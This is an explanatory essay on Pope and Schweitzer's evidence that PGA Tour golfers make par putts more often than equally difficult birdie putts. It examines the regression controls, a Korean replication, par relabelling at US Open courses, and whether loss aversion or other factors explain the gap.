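# Par and birdie putts: Pope and Schweitzer's evidence of loss aversion in professional golfers

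## Why can golf putts test whether experts are loss averse?

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Psychologists and economists have found it in many laboratory experiments, but they disagree about how much of it remains among experienced people competing for real money. Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, studied this question using more than 2.5 million putts from the PGA Tour, the leading men's professional golf circuit in the United States. They found that professionals make putts for par somewhat more often than equally difficult putts for birdie, although either kind saves exactly one stroke, and they interpreted the difference as loss aversion.

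### How golf counts strokes

A golfer starts each hole by hitting a ball from an area called the tee towards a hole that may be several hundred yards away, and counts every stroke until the ball drops in. The hole is on the green, a patch of very short grass. The golfer reaches the green with an approach shot, then finishes by rolling the ball towards the hole with gentle strokes called putts.

The tournaments in Pope and Schweitzer's data all used stroke play, in which the player with the fewest total strokes wins. On the PGA Tour, a tournament has 72 holes, played 18 a day over four days. About 150 players start, and roughly the bottom third are eliminated after the second round. The rest share the prize money, which averaged about $5 million a tournament in 2008. The winner typically takes 18 percent and the shares fall steeply from there, so one stroke can be worth a lot of money.

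Each hole also has a par, a standard score of 3, 4 or 5 strokes. Finishing one stroke under par is a birdie, and two under is an eagle; one over is a bogey, and two over is a double bogey. A par putt earns the player par if it goes in, and a birdie putt earns a birdie. Golfers take these labels seriously, circling the holes they played under par on their scorecards and drawing squares around those they played over par. Broadcasters also report scores relative to par. But in stroke play, par plays no part in calculating a player's total.

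Take two holes, each with a par of 4. On hole 1 the player has a putt for par, on hole 2 a putt for birdie, and after any miss the next putt goes in. The strokes for the two holes together are:

| | Birdie putt drops | Birdie putt misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Par putt drops** | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| **Par putt misses** | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 4 = 9 |

Making the par putt lowers the total by one, whatever happens on the other hole. So does making the birdie putt.

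A par putt and a birdie putt can also be physically identical. On a par 4, two players may each have a ten-foot putt on the same line to the same hole, one for birdie after two strokes and the other for par after three. A player who cares only about the total score has no reason to try harder on one putt than on the other.

### Gains, losses and the single hole

In the standard economic account, people judge an outcome by their resulting total wealth or, in golf, their total strokes. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed an alternative, prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Two features of the theory matter for golf. First, the value curve is steeper for losses than for gains, with a kink at the reference point. The ratio of the loss slope to the gain slope is λ, and λ = 1 means no loss aversion. Second, the curve flattens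 with distance from the reference point in both directions, so a second lost stroke hurts less than the first. This flattening makes people more cautious over gains and more willing to gamble over losses, a difference that Pope and Schweitzer call the risk shift.

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. But individuals vary a lot. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran three surveys representative of the US population, with real payoffs and 3,000 respondents in all, and found that around half would accept gambles that lose money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students and other laboratory subjects, had put the loss-averse share at 70 to 90 percent. So an average near 2 is weak evidence that any given golfer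 is loss averse.

How much loss aversion affects behaviour depends on what people count as one decision. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) would refuse a coin toss to win $160 or lose $100, because its value is half of 160 minus half of 2 × 100, or −20. The same person would accept two tosses offered as a package. The outcomes are then +$320 a quarter of the time, +$60 half the time and −$200 a quarter of the time, so with the loss counted double, the package is worth 80 + 30 − 100 = +10.

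Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999), in *Choice Bracketing*, called judging each choice in isolation "narrow bracketing" and assessing choices together "broad bracketing". They concluded from a wide review of the evidence that broad bracketing generally leaves people better off, and that people often fail to use it even when they easily could. They also acknowledged that narrower bracketing sometimes produces better decisions.

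Pope and Schweitzer hypothesize that golfers bracket narrowly, judging each hole separately with par as the reference point. The table shows two ways of taking 8 strokes over two holes. A player who makes two pars is at zero on both. A bogey and a birdie add up to the same 8 strokes, but with λ = 2 a player who judges each hole separately feels −2 on one and +1 on the other, for a net of −1. The hypothesis requires both narrow bracketing and loss aversion. A loss-averse player who thought only of the 72-hole total would treat par and birdie putts alike, and so would a player who went hole by hole with a λ of 1.

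Tiger Woods, the top-ranked player in 2007, described something close to this after a round that year. He said of big par putts, "I think it's more important to make those than birdie putts," because dropping a shot hurts a player psychologically. Pope and Schweitzer quote the remark but consider it perhaps their least persuasive evidence. That seems right, since what players tell reporters is a poor measure of how they putt.

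### The doubt about experts

By 2011 few economists disputed that laboratory subjects show loss aversion, but it was unclear whether loss aversion mattered outside the laboratory. In a passage that Pope and Schweitzer quote from *Homo economicus evolves*, a short article in *Science*, Levitt and List (2008) observed that the strongest evidence for behavioural anomalies comes "in nearly every instance" from the laboratory, and that there are many reasons to suspect it will not carry over to real markets. In one of their examples, sports-card dealers in a laboratory repaid generous offers with better cards than they had to supply, but in their ordinary market the same dealers supplied far lower quality for the same offers and hardly responded to generosity.

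That example is about reciprocity, but List's own experiments with traders challenged loss aversion more directly. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, studied the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. Economists commonly explain the effect by loss aversion, because giving the thing up counts as a loss. In two working marketplaces, the effect was weaker among more experienced traders. This could be because people without the bias stay in the market longer, so List also ran an experiment to separate the two explanations, and concluded that experience itself explained much of the difference.

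List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, then tested the two theories against each other with more than 375 participants in a marketplace. Prospect theory adequately described the behavior of inexperienced consumers, but those with intense market experience behaved largely as neoclassical theory predicts. List found that most of the learning was in selling, as experienced traders had become more willing to part with what they owned.

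Sceptics such as Levitt and List expected experience, competition and high stakes to remove a bias, and professional golf has plenty of all three. List's traders chose whether to exchange one object for another, so their choices showed their preferences directly. A golfer, however, wants to hole a putt whether it is for par or birdie, so there is no such choice to observe. Pope and Schweitzer therefore needed a model of effort to explain how a preference could produce a difference in accuracy.

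### From loss aversion to accuracy

Let x be the player's score on the hole, in strokes under par, if the putt goes in. So x is 1 for a birdie putt, 0 for a par putt and −1 for a bogey putt. In the model, a player who misses always makes the next putt and finishes the hole at x − 1.

The chance of making the putt is f(e, z) plus random noise, where e is the player's effort and z stands for everything that makes the putt hard or easy, such as its length. More effort raises the chance, or at least never lowers it, and extra effort helps no more than the effort before it. Effort has a cost, and each further unit costs more than the last. (The printed article has the inequality sign for this last condition the wrong way round.)

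The test depends on golfers not putting full effort into every putt. If they did, loss-averse players could not try harder on the putts they cared about more, and would putt just like anyone else. Pope and Schweitzer defend this assumption with earlier studies of professional golf, by Ehrenberg and Bognanno in 1990 and Brown in 2007, in which performance varied with players' incentives.

The value of a score is

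V(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and V(x) = λx if x < 0.

Leaving out the noise, the player chooses e to maximise

U = f(e, z) · V(x) + [1 − f(e, z)] · V(x − 1) − cost(e).

A little more effort raises the chance of getting V(x) instead of V(x − 1), and it adds to the cost. The best level of effort is the one at which these balance:

cost′(e) = f′(e) · [V(x) − V(x − 1)],

where the primes mark the change that one more small unit of effort brings. Dividing by f′(e) leaves marginal cost over marginal effect on one side and, on the other, the difference between making and missing, which one can call the stake of the putt. For a birdie putt the stake is V(1) − V(0) = 1. For a par putt it is V(0) − V(−1) = 0 − (−λ) = λ. Since the ratio cost′(e)/f′(e) climbs as effort increases, a player with λ above 1 tries harder on the par putt and makes it more often. At λ = 1 the two stakes are equal and the label makes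 no difference.

Pope and Schweitzer then let the value curve flatten as gains and losses grow. The value of a gain changes from x to x^α, and the value of a loss changes from λx to −λ(−x)^β, where α and β are below 1. The stakes below use λ = 2 and, for illustration, α = β = 0.8.

| Putt for | λ = 1, straight lines | λ = 2, straight lines | λ = 2, flattening curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
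| Birdie | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Par | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bogey | 1 | 2 | 1.48 |
| Double bogey | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |

Pope and Schweitzer's main prediction is about accuracy and corresponds to the middle column. Players should make putts for par, bogey and double bogey more often than equally difficult putts for birdie and eagle. Diminishing sensitivity, the flattening in the last column, also predicts that players should putt more accurately for birdie than for eagle, for par than for bogey, and for bogey than for double bogey.

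The two predictions can conflict. If the exponents are 0.5 instead of 0.8, the stake of a bogey putt falls to 0.83, below that of a birdie putt, so the accuracy prediction fails for that pair. Comparing par putts with birdie putts is safer, because their stakes stay at λ and 1 whatever the exponents are.

The remaining prediction is the risk shift, which requires the model to allow for a second miss. A player can hit a putt softly, which makes it less likely to drop but leaves an easier next putt. In the last column, holing a birdie putt is worth 1 more than taking two putts, while taking three turns par into bogey and is worth 2 less. For a par putt, holing it is worth 2 more than taking two putts, while taking three is worth only 1.48 less. Players should therefore be more cautious with birdie putts, hitting them less hard and leaving more of them short of the hole.

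### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how λ produces a gap in accuracy. Suppose a player who puts effort e into a certain putt has a 0.50 + 0.03e chance of making it, and the disutility of that effort is 0.015e². One more unit of effort adds 0.03 to the chance, and its marginal disutility is 0.03e. The player chooses e so that 0.03 times the stake equals 0.03e, which makes e equal to the stake. With λ = 2, e is 1 for birdie and 2 for par, so the player makes 53 percent of birdie putts and 56 percent of par putts, a gap of 3 percentage points.

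A second player is more loss averse, with λ = 3, but his putting responds only half as much to effort. His chance of success is 0.50 + 0.015e, and his cost of effort is 0.0075e². The marginal cost of effort divided by the marginal gain in his chance of success is again e, so his effort is 1 for birdie and 3 for par. He makes 51.5 percent of birdie putts and 54.5 percent of par putts, and the gap is again 3 percentage points. The overall level of success does not distinguish the two players either. If the second player is a slightly better putter, starting from 0.515 instead of 0.50, his rates become 53 and 56 percent, the same as the first player's.

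In both versions the gap equals (λ − 1) times the accuracy gained from one unit of effort. The gap is zero when λ is 1, so within the model a gap is evidence of some loss aversion. Estimating λ from the size of the gap also requires knowing how much effort improves putting, which records of where the ball stopped don't show.

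## How large is the gap once the putts are equally difficult?

The data came from the PGA Tour's ShotLink system. About 250 workers a week set up lasers around each hole and record where every ball stops, in three dimensions and to within an inch. Pope and Schweitzer used 239 tournaments completed between 2004 and 2009 and kept only players with at least 1,000 putts, because regressions on the full sample would take weeks or fail to run. That left 2,525,161 putts by 421 players. Par putts make up 47.0 percent of them and birdie putts 39.8 percent, so most of the evidence comes from comparing those two.

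### Why the raw numbers mislead

Pope and Schweitzer's summary statistics imply that players made about 83 percent of their par putts and 28 percent of their birdie putts. Most of that 55-point difference is due to distance. A player who reaches the green in two strokes fewer than par has a first putt for birdie, often a long one. If it misses, the ball usually stops near the hole, leaving a short putt for par. The same pattern appears in the Korean men's tour records from 2020 that Lee (2026) analysed in *Loss Aversion and Learning in Professional Golf Putting*. Nearly two thirds of the par putts were second putts, and about 43 percent of par putts started within two feet of the hole, compared with 2 percent of birdie putts.

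Comparing only putts of roughly similar length reduces the differences in difficulty, but not enough. *The urgency effect* (Yocom, 2008) describes analyst Mark Sweeney's study of almost 90,000 ShotLink putts, done before Pope and Schweitzer published. Between three and six feet, 92 percent of tour players did better when putting for par or bogey than for birdie or eagle. Tiger Woods made 49 of 59 birdie putts from that range in one year and 16 of 17 bogey putts. At his birdie rate, he would have made about 14 of the 17, two fewer than he did.

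In *Study*, an excerpt from a statistical guide to the 2013–14 season, Hunt reports that PGA Tour players made 39.8 percent of their birdie putts from 5 to 15 feet and 52.6 percent of their putts for par or worse from the same range. Only two players made a higher percentage of their birdie putts. But a 15-foot putt is much harder than a 5-foot one, and if the putts for par or worse were shorter on average, that alone would produce a gap.

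### Adding the controls

Pope and Schweitzer estimated equations of this form:

made = player effect + hole effect + β · label + γ · controls + error,

where "made" is 1 if the putt drops and 0 if it misses, and the label says whether the putt is for eagle, birdie, par, bogey or double bogey. With par as the baseline, β for birdie putts is the par-birdie gap with its sign reversed.

The most important control is distance. Pope and Schweitzer entered it as a seventh-order polynomial (distance, its square and so on up to the seventh power) so that the fitted curve could follow the actual success rate. Their first estimates used a logit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes. With distance as the only control, the success rate for birdie and eagle putts was 2.0 percentage points lower than for all other putts, and the rate for birdie putts alone was 1.9 points lower than for par putts.

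Pope and Schweitzer then switched to a linear model, because a logit is slow to compute with many fixed effects and their most detailed version had more than 300,000. The switch by itself raised the birdie gap to 3.6 points. A likely reason is that a logit lets the gap shrink towards zero on tap-ins, which players almost always make, whether for par or birdie. The linear model fits one gap for all lengths and gives the most weight to lengths at which par and birdie putts are both common. The baseline for the later estimates is therefore 3.6, not 2.0.

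The table gives the linear estimates, as differences from the success rate of par putts in percentage points.

| Controls besides distance | Birdie | Eagle | Bogey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.6 | −4.0 | +0.4 |
| Player | −3.6 | −3.9 | +0.5 |
| Player, earlier putts | −2.6 | −3.0 | +0.1 |
| Player, earlier putts, hole | −2.9 | −4.2 | +0.3 |
| Player, earlier putts, location (16 areas per hole) | −2.8 | −3.6 | +0.2 |
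| Player, earlier putts, tournament score on each hole | −3.0 | −6.4 | +0.6 |

Player effects account for the possibility that golfers who hit well from the tee, and so get many birdie putts, are poor putters. Including these effects does not change the birdie gap.

Earlier putts on the green matter more, because a player who has already putted there knows something about its speed and slope, and par putts are more often second putts. When Pope and Schweitzer controlled for the number of putts the player and the player's partner had already taken on the green, the birdie gap fell by a full percentage point. They got nearly the same result using only first putts. They attribute the better second putts to learning, but concede that players may also try especially hard to avoid taking three putts, or may change their reference point once they reach the green. If so, this control removes some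 of the loss aversion they were trying to measure.

The gap could also reflect differences between holes. If holes with easy fairways had difficult greens, players would face more of their birdie putts on difficult greens. Tournament staff usually move the hole to a new spot on the green each round, so Pope and Schweitzer gave every hole in every round its own fixed effect, 17,096 in all. With these controls, the gap widened slightly, which suggests that easy fairways tend to go with easy greens.

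Two putts of the same length on the same green can differ in slope. In *This commonplace golf strategy doesn’t actually work*, Broadie explains that players strike uphill putts harder, so the ball curves less and misjudging the slope matters less. From eight feet, they make about five percent more of the uphill putts. Hunt at first suspected that birdie putts were more often downhill. This is plausible because a player hitting a short approach shot can avoid the awkward parts of the green more easily than one hitting from far away.

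To account for slope, Pope and Schweitzer divided the area around each hole into four wedges, then eight, and then sixteen areas by splitting each of the eight wedges at 137 inches from the hole. Putts from the same wedge cross roughly the same ground. The birdie gap was 2.8 points in all three versions.

The last row of the table replaces location with the player's score in the tournament. Suppose two golfers are on the second hole. One birdied the first and is putting for par, while the other made par on the first and is putting for birdie. Either will be one under par if the putt goes in. Pope and Schweitzer compared only putts that would leave players on the same score, which ruled out the possibility that birdie putts come disproportionately from players who have fallen behind and stopped trying. The gap in this comparison was 3.0 points.

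Players do worse on eagle putts than on birdie putts, as prospect theory's flattening curve predicts, but contrary to that curve they make bogey putts very slightly more often than par putts.

### Pairs from the same spot

Each wedge is one eighth of the circle around the hole, so 15 feet out it is almost 12 feet wide, and the slope can change within it. So for each par putt, Pope and Schweitzer also looked for the closest birdie putt on the same hole in the same round.

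| Furthest apart | Pairs | Par putts made | Birdie putts made | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inch | 2,828 | 88.0% | 83.5% | 4.5 |
| 2 inches | 9,547 | 90.5% | 87.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 inches | 33,239 | 91.2% | 89.7% | 1.5 |
| 8 inches | 97,281 | 90.0% | 88.1% | 1.9 |
| 24 inches | 329,793 | 84.3% | 81.2% | 3.1 |

The most closely matched pairs have the largest gap, 4.5 percentage points, but there are fewer of them than in any looser match. If the two success rates are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for that gap runs from about 1.9 to 7.1, which includes most of the gaps from the looser matches (1.5 to 3.1). Most of the matched putts are only three to four and a half feet long. Players miss few putts of that length, which leaves less room for a gap than there would be at ten feet.

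Matching putts by location controls almost completely for slope, but not for what the player has learned from earlier putts, because a par putt from four feet is often a second putt and a birdie putt from the same spot usually is not. In their web appendix, Pope and Schweitzer ran regressions on the pairs within 24 inches of each other. With controls for distance and player, the gap was 2.8 points. Controlling for earlier putts reduced it by over 40 percent, to 1.6, and adding hole effects raised it to 1.8. Because they account for earlier putts, these last two estimates are a better guide than the 4.5 points from the closest pairs.

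### What a chip teaches

The most serious doubt about these estimates concerns the shot before the first putt. On a par 4, a player whose first putt is for birdie has usually just hit the ball from the fairway, perhaps 150 yards away. A player whose first putt is for par has taken one more stroke, often a chip or pitch (a short shot from near the green), and has just watched from close by as the ball landed and rolled on the grass around the hole. Hunt also argues that a chip gives a player a feel for the green. Controlling for the number of earlier putts doesn't capture this difference, because neither player has putted yet, and neither does matching the positions of their balls to the inch.

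Pope and Schweitzer acknowledge that they cannot control for everything that leads up to a putt, because the earlier shots determine whether it is for par or birdie. On a par 3, for example, a first putt for birdie follows the tee shot, and hardly any par putts follow an approach shot of that length. Only par 5s and some par 4s offer enough of both kinds of putt after similar approach shots.

Pope and Schweitzer kept only putts that followed an approach shot of more than 50 yards, or more than 100, because a player can learn little about the green from that far away. Separately, they controlled for the length of the approach shot, again with a polynomial. The birdie gap fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 percentage points and the eagle gap to between 0.8 and 1.0. Both stayed highly significant, and the gap still narrowed over the four rounds.

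The gap is roughly three quarters smaller than the 2.8 points that remained after controlling for location. Pope and Schweitzer mention this result in a single paragraph and leave it out of their main tables. In their introduction, they give the gap as approximately 2 points and treat learning about the green as an explanation they have ruled out, which is too strong a claim for learning from approach shots.

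Pope and Schweitzer offer three possible reasons for the smaller estimates. The first is that players learn from their approach shots, in which case the earlier figures were too high. For this to explain the whole drop, a chip would have to raise the success rate of the next putt by about two percentage points. That doesn't seem too large, given how much earlier putts matter.

Noise is another possible explanation, but a weak one for a fall of this size, even though these regressions use less variation. If an estimate of 0.7 points is significant at the 1 percent level, its standard error is below 0.3, and the 95 percent interval ends before 1.3. A true gap of 2.8 points in the same sample would be very unlikely to produce an estimate this low.

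Their remaining suggestion is that expectations had changed the reference point. Professionals often expect to beat par on a par 5, so a birdie there may feel like the normal result and a par like a loss. Players would then try hard on birdie putts too, and the gap would shrink. This is possible, but the web appendix gives it little support. If expectations shrank the gap, it should be smaller on easy holes. Pope and Schweitzer sorted holes into fifths by difficulty and found a birdie gap of 3.4 points on the easiest holes and 2.3 on the hardest. However, those regressions control only for distance, so differences in learning could be hiding an effect of expectations.

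Learning is therefore the simplest explanation, and 0.6 to 0.8 points is the safer estimate of how much the par or birdie label itself matters. That estimate comes from a restricted set of holes and approach shots, so the gap could be larger elsewhere. But the estimates near 3 points all include any advantage a player gains from a chip, so they don't isolate the effect of par.

### The Korean tour

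Lee's study comes closest to replicating the analysis on another tour. It covers 104,281 putts from nine of the eleven tournaments on the Korea Professional Golfers' Association Tour in 2020, and its main comparisons use putts of less than 20 feet. Lee found that players made par putts more often than birdie putts of the same length. Among first putts alone, the difference was smaller but still significant at the 1 percent level at every distance except 1, 6 and 19 feet. Players also hit par putts harder, so the ball more often reached or passed the hole.

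In a logistic regression with player effects, Lee found no par advantage at one foot and a growing one after that. Putting Lee's coefficients back into the equation gives these success rates for first putts:

| Length | Birdie putt | Par putt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 feet | 84% | 86% | 3 |
| 10 feet | 44% | 54% | 11 |
| 20 feet | 21% | 31% | 11 |

Lee's gap is several times larger than Pope and Schweitzer's at the longer distances, but there are reasons to doubt its size. Lee's published rates at 10 feet contradict one another. Lee reports an overall success rate of 46.48 percent for par putts from that distance, but 55.91 percent for first putts and 78.66 percent for second putts. The overall rate should lie between the other two, but it is below both. Third putts for par can't explain this, because there were only 117 in the whole dataset. The birdie figures have the same problem.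 Lee puts the overall par rate 19.27 points above the birdie rate, which implies a birdie rate of 27.21 percent. That is below the reported birdie rates for both first putts (45.85 percent) and second putts (68.96 percent).

The regression agrees fairly well with the separate rates, so the overall rates are probably wrong, and so is the 19-point gap. That still leaves a second-putt rate of almost 79 percent, which is hard to believe. PGA Tour players made about 41 percent of their putts from 10 feet in 2022–23, according to Golf Monthly's *What Percentage Of 10ft Putts Do PGA Tour Pros Make?* Knowing the green helps, but it is unlikely to help Korean professionals that much.

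Lee's results are better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size. Lee had no data on the slope or speed of the greens or on exactly where the holes were cut, and did not control for players' standing in the tournament. Lee also concludes that the advantage among first putts does not depend on learning, but restricting the sample to first putts removes only what players learn from earlier putts. Many of those first putts for par would have followed a chip, and Lee did not control for the length of the shot before the putt.

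## Is loss aversion the cause of the gap?

Pope and Schweitzer's explanation is that golfers treat par as a reference point and that scoring worse than par matters more to them than scoring better than par. Par could matter to golfers without losses weighing more, because whether a putt is for par or birdie might also change how closely a player concentrates or which shot seems sensible. Most of the evidence beyond the gap itself supports the claim about par better than the claim about losses.

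### Does par act as a reference point?

The gap shrinks as a tournament goes on. With controls for distance, player, earlier putts and hole, Pope and Schweitzer found these gaps, in percentage points:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Players who completed all four rounds | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The players who made the cut had a larger gap in round 1 than the whole field, so the elimination of the other players cannot explain the decline in the gap.

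A purely physical cause would not explain why the gap narrows over the four rounds. If birdie putts simply started from more awkward places, they would do so on the last day as much as on the first. Pope and Schweitzer argue that the narrowing also counts against learning about the green, but this argument is weaker. By the fourth round a player has usually putted on every green three times, so he probably learns less from a chip than he did on the first day. A better reply to the learning explanation is that the gap still narrowed when Pope and Schweitzer looked only at putts that followed long approach shots.

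Pope and Schweitzer's own explanation is that par stands out most in the first round, and that rivals' scores compete with it for players' attention later. Golfers call the third round "moving day" because the players who made the cut then try to climb the rankings. Pope and Schweitzer had no measure of what players were thinking about, but a study of another sport makes their explanation more plausible. *Varying reference-point salience* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2025) uses a rule change in ski jumping. In World Cup events, 50 jumpers enter the first round and the best 30 go on to compete for prize money, so a jumper who comes 30th in qualifying has some reason to expect to advance. Until the 2016–17 season, the top ten in the standings skipped qualifying, so the jumper who was effectively 30th was listed as number 20. After that, everyone had to qualify, and the jumper who was 30th was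 listed as number 30. After the change, jumpers ranked 30th or just above did better in the first round than those ranked just below. There was no such difference before the change, although all the jumpers knew how the ranks worked.

A more direct way to test whether par matters is to change a hole's par without changing the hole. The United States Golf Association (USGA), which runs the US Open, has done roughly this at two courses. The second hole at Pebble Beach in California was a par 5 in three US Opens and has been a par 4 in every one there since 2000. The ninth at Oakmont in Pennsylvania went from par 5 to par 4 in 2007. Elmore and Urbaczewski (2021), in *Loss Aversion in Professional Golf*, compared scores from six US Opens at Pebble Beach and five at Oakmont, and concluded that the change in par alone affected how top golfers played.

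Their estimates changed between versions. In a draft from early 2019, which SmartCompany's *Does labelling a hole par four or five change golfer performance?* quotes, players took 0.22 to 0.31 fewer strokes when the hole was a par 4. By June, according to The Fried Egg's *Major Mailbag* (2019), the ranges were 0.010 to 0.187 strokes at Pebble Beach and 0.022 to 0.220 at Oakmont. For the published article, which added the 2019 US Open at Pebble Beach, Augusta Business Daily's *Simon Says* gives 0.13 to 0.32 and 0.03 to 0.22. Players took fewer strokes on the par 4 in every version, but the size of the difference depends a good deal on the data and the model.

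The main worry is that every par-5 score comes from an earlier year than every par-4 score on the same course, and players have since become fitter and their equipment has improved. The USGA has written that people seem to expect each generation to hit the ball farther than the last. Kmetz (2019) objected in *Par Matters*, on a golf forum, that every player can now reach these two greens in two strokes, while fewer than half could in the late twentieth century.

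According to Costa's *What Pebble Beach's Second Hole Reveals About the Mind of a Golfer* (2019), Elmore and Urbaczewski reply that no hole that kept its par on either course showed a consistent fall in scores over the same period. They also controlled for the weather. The reply is evidence against a general improvement in play, but it does not fully answer Kmetz. Extra distance saves the most strokes on a hole that players could almost reach in two before and can easily reach now. That may well describe the two relabelled holes better than the others, and may be part of the reason the USGA relabelled them.

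Even if the whole relabelling effect is real, little of it can come from putting. A par-birdie gap of 3 percentage points is worth 0.03 strokes on a putt, and the relabelling estimates are up to ten times that. Costa reports that players played the holes more aggressively as par 4s. Jordan Spieth, who won the regular PGA Tour event at Pebble Beach in 2017, told him that the label changes how he feels about stopping short of a ditch in front of the green. On a par 5 he can still look forward to a birdie putt, but on a par 4 he thinks, "I don't want to make a bogey." The golf psychologist Bob Rotella told Costa instead that people aim for whatever number they see. That explanation also fits the lower scores but, unlike Spieth's, doesn't involve a loss.

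### Par or the expected score?

Golfers might measure themselves against the score they expect rather than against par. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that reference points come from rational expectations.

Pope and Schweitzer tested this by using the field's average score on each hole as the expected score. If expectations set the reference point, the gap should be widest on holes where players average par and should shrink on harder and easier holes. It should disappear on a hole that averages one over par, where par and birdie putts would both be for gains, and on a hole that averages one under, where missing either putt would be a loss.

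Real holes vary much less than that. The hardest fifth averaged 0.33 strokes over par and the easiest fifth 0.30 under, so the theory predicts only a partial fall in the gap. Suppose the value curve is straight except for a kink at the expected score, and accuracy rises in proportion to the stake. On the hardest holes, the reference point is a third of a stroke over par, so only two thirds of the stroke at stake on a par putt counts as a loss. The gap should then be two thirds of the 2.9 points on holes that average par, or about 1.9 points. The same reasoning gives about 2.0 points on the easiest holes.

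The gap fell to 2.3 on the hardest holes but did not fall on the easiest, where a reference point based on expectations should have produced a drop of similar size. Pope and Schweitzer conclude that their results offer some support for expectations, and they also found that players made bogey putts relatively more often as holes got harder, as that theory predicts. Par still looks like the better guess for the reference point, given the result on easy holes. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024) also lists par as a "focal outcome" and keeps expectations as a separate category.

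### Are players more cautious over birdie putts?

If par is the reference point, prospect theory also predicts that players will putt more cautiously for birdie than for par. Players usually try to hit a putt hard enough to roll a little past the hole if it misses, and the average miss stops 15 to 25 inches beyond it. Pope and Schweitzer compared where missed putts stopped, controlling for length, player, earlier putts and hole. Missed birdie putts travelled 0.19 inches less than missed par putts and were 0.3 percentage points more likely to stop short of the hole. On putts longer than 270 inches (22.5 feet), the differences were 1.59 inches and 1.9 percentage points.

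Looking only at misses could distort this comparison, but it would probably make the difference between par and birdie putts look smaller. A putt drops only if it is straight enough and hard enough. If players aim par putts better, more of the firmly struck ones go in, which leaves a larger share of short putts among the par misses. Even so, missed birdie putts came up short more often than missed par putts.

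Caution explains only part of the gap. On putts under 200 inches, or about 17 feet, Pope and Schweitzer found no difference in how hard players hit the ball, yet most of the matched pairs that showed a gap were putts of only three to four and a half feet. Players also missed birdie putts further to the left or right, which caution about distance does not explain. The softer stroke raised their chance of making the next putt by only about 0.1 percentage points, far less than the accuracy they lost on the first.

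Lee's Korean data show a similar mixture. From 10 feet, par putts were 4.62 percentage points more likely than birdie putts to reach the hole or go past it. Bolder putts should leave longer second putts, but missed par putts were more likely than missed birdie putts to finish within a foot of the hole, and three-putts were about equally common after both. Lee suggests that players facing a par putt also guard against a double bogey. More simply, they may have judged the speed of par putts better because they took more care or knew more about the green.

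The results for bogey putts fit the theory poorly. With λ = 2 and exponents of 0.8, as in the earlier example, holing a bogey putt is worth 1.48 more than taking two putts, and three-putting is worth 1.33 less. Those stakes are much closer to a par putt's (2 and 1.48) than to a birdie putt's (1 and 2), so players should hit bogey putts almost as boldly as par putts. But they left missed bogey putts short 0.7 percentage points more often than missed par putts, a bigger difference than for birdie putts. Pope and Schweitzer point out that the estimates are imprecise because players miss few bogey putts. The difference also vanished on the longest putts.

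The risk shift does not require losses to weigh more than gains. If the exponents stay at 0.8 but λ is 1, holing a birdie putt is worth 1 more than two-putting, and three-putting is worth 1 less. Holing a par putt is also worth 1 more than two-putting, but three-putting is worth only 0.74 less, because the second lost stroke hurts less than the first. A player with no loss aversion would still putt more boldly for par than for birdie. So the softer birdie putts are evidence that players treat par as a reference point, but only weak evidence about λ.

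The same applies to golfers who take risks after a bad start to a hole. McFall (2016), in *Loss Aversion on the Links*, studied par 5s on the PGA Tour and found that players with a penalty from their first shot then played more aggressively than players without one, and did worse over the rest of the hole. McFall's university at the time, Wake Forest, says that this held for balls hit into water at the side of the hole and for balls hit out of bounds. A flattening curve would lead players to take such gambles even if they gave losses no extra weight. Players who hit a terrible tee shot may also be playing badly that day, which would hurt their scores too.

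### Nervousness and overconfidence

A birdie putt usually follows good shots, which could make a player overconfident and careless. Pope and Schweitzer looked for signs of this in scores on consecutive holes. If success made players overconfident, they should do worse after a good hole. Instead they did very slightly better, and a player who beat the average by a stroke on one hole beat it by 0.004 strokes on the next. This is a weak test, because overconfidence could affect a putt just after a good approach shot and be gone by the next tee. Players who are in good form all day also tend to follow one good hole with another, which could hide any harm from overconfidence.

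Pope and Schweitzer also argue that overconfident people act aggressively, whereas golfers hit birdie putts softly. This argument is reasonable for long putts but doesn't help with short ones, where players hit par and birdie putts equally hard and the gap could still come from a lapse in concentration.

The case is stronger against nervousness, the idea that players value birdies so highly that they choke. Professionals face almost as many birdie putts as par putts, so birdie putts are not unusual for them. The gap was also still 3.0 points between par and birdie putts that would leave players on the same tournament score. The strongest evidence is that the gap was smallest in the final round, when the prize money is closest and players should be most nervous. Pope and Schweitzer also count the softer birdie putts as evidence against nervousness, but a nervous player might easily leave a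 putt short.

### Attention without extra weight

Researchers dispute whether people generally weigh losses more than gains. David Gal and Derek Rucker (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains do. The strongest reply is the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which found a mean λ of almost 2 by pooling hundreds of estimates, whereas critics can point to selected experiments. But that mean depends on how the pooled studies measured λ. Yechiam and Hochman (2012), in *Losses as modulators of attention*, argue that many experiments ask people to accept or reject a gamble, so a preference for leaving things as they are can be mistaken for loss aversion. They also argue that large stakes make people avoid risk whether or not losses are involved. In one study they cite, 77 percent of participants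 refused an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500. In another, with a hypothetical even chance of winning or losing 500 shekels (about $120), only 51 percent chose the safe option. The meta-analysis makes it reasonable to expect loss aversion in golfers, but it cannot show that loss aversion improves their putting.

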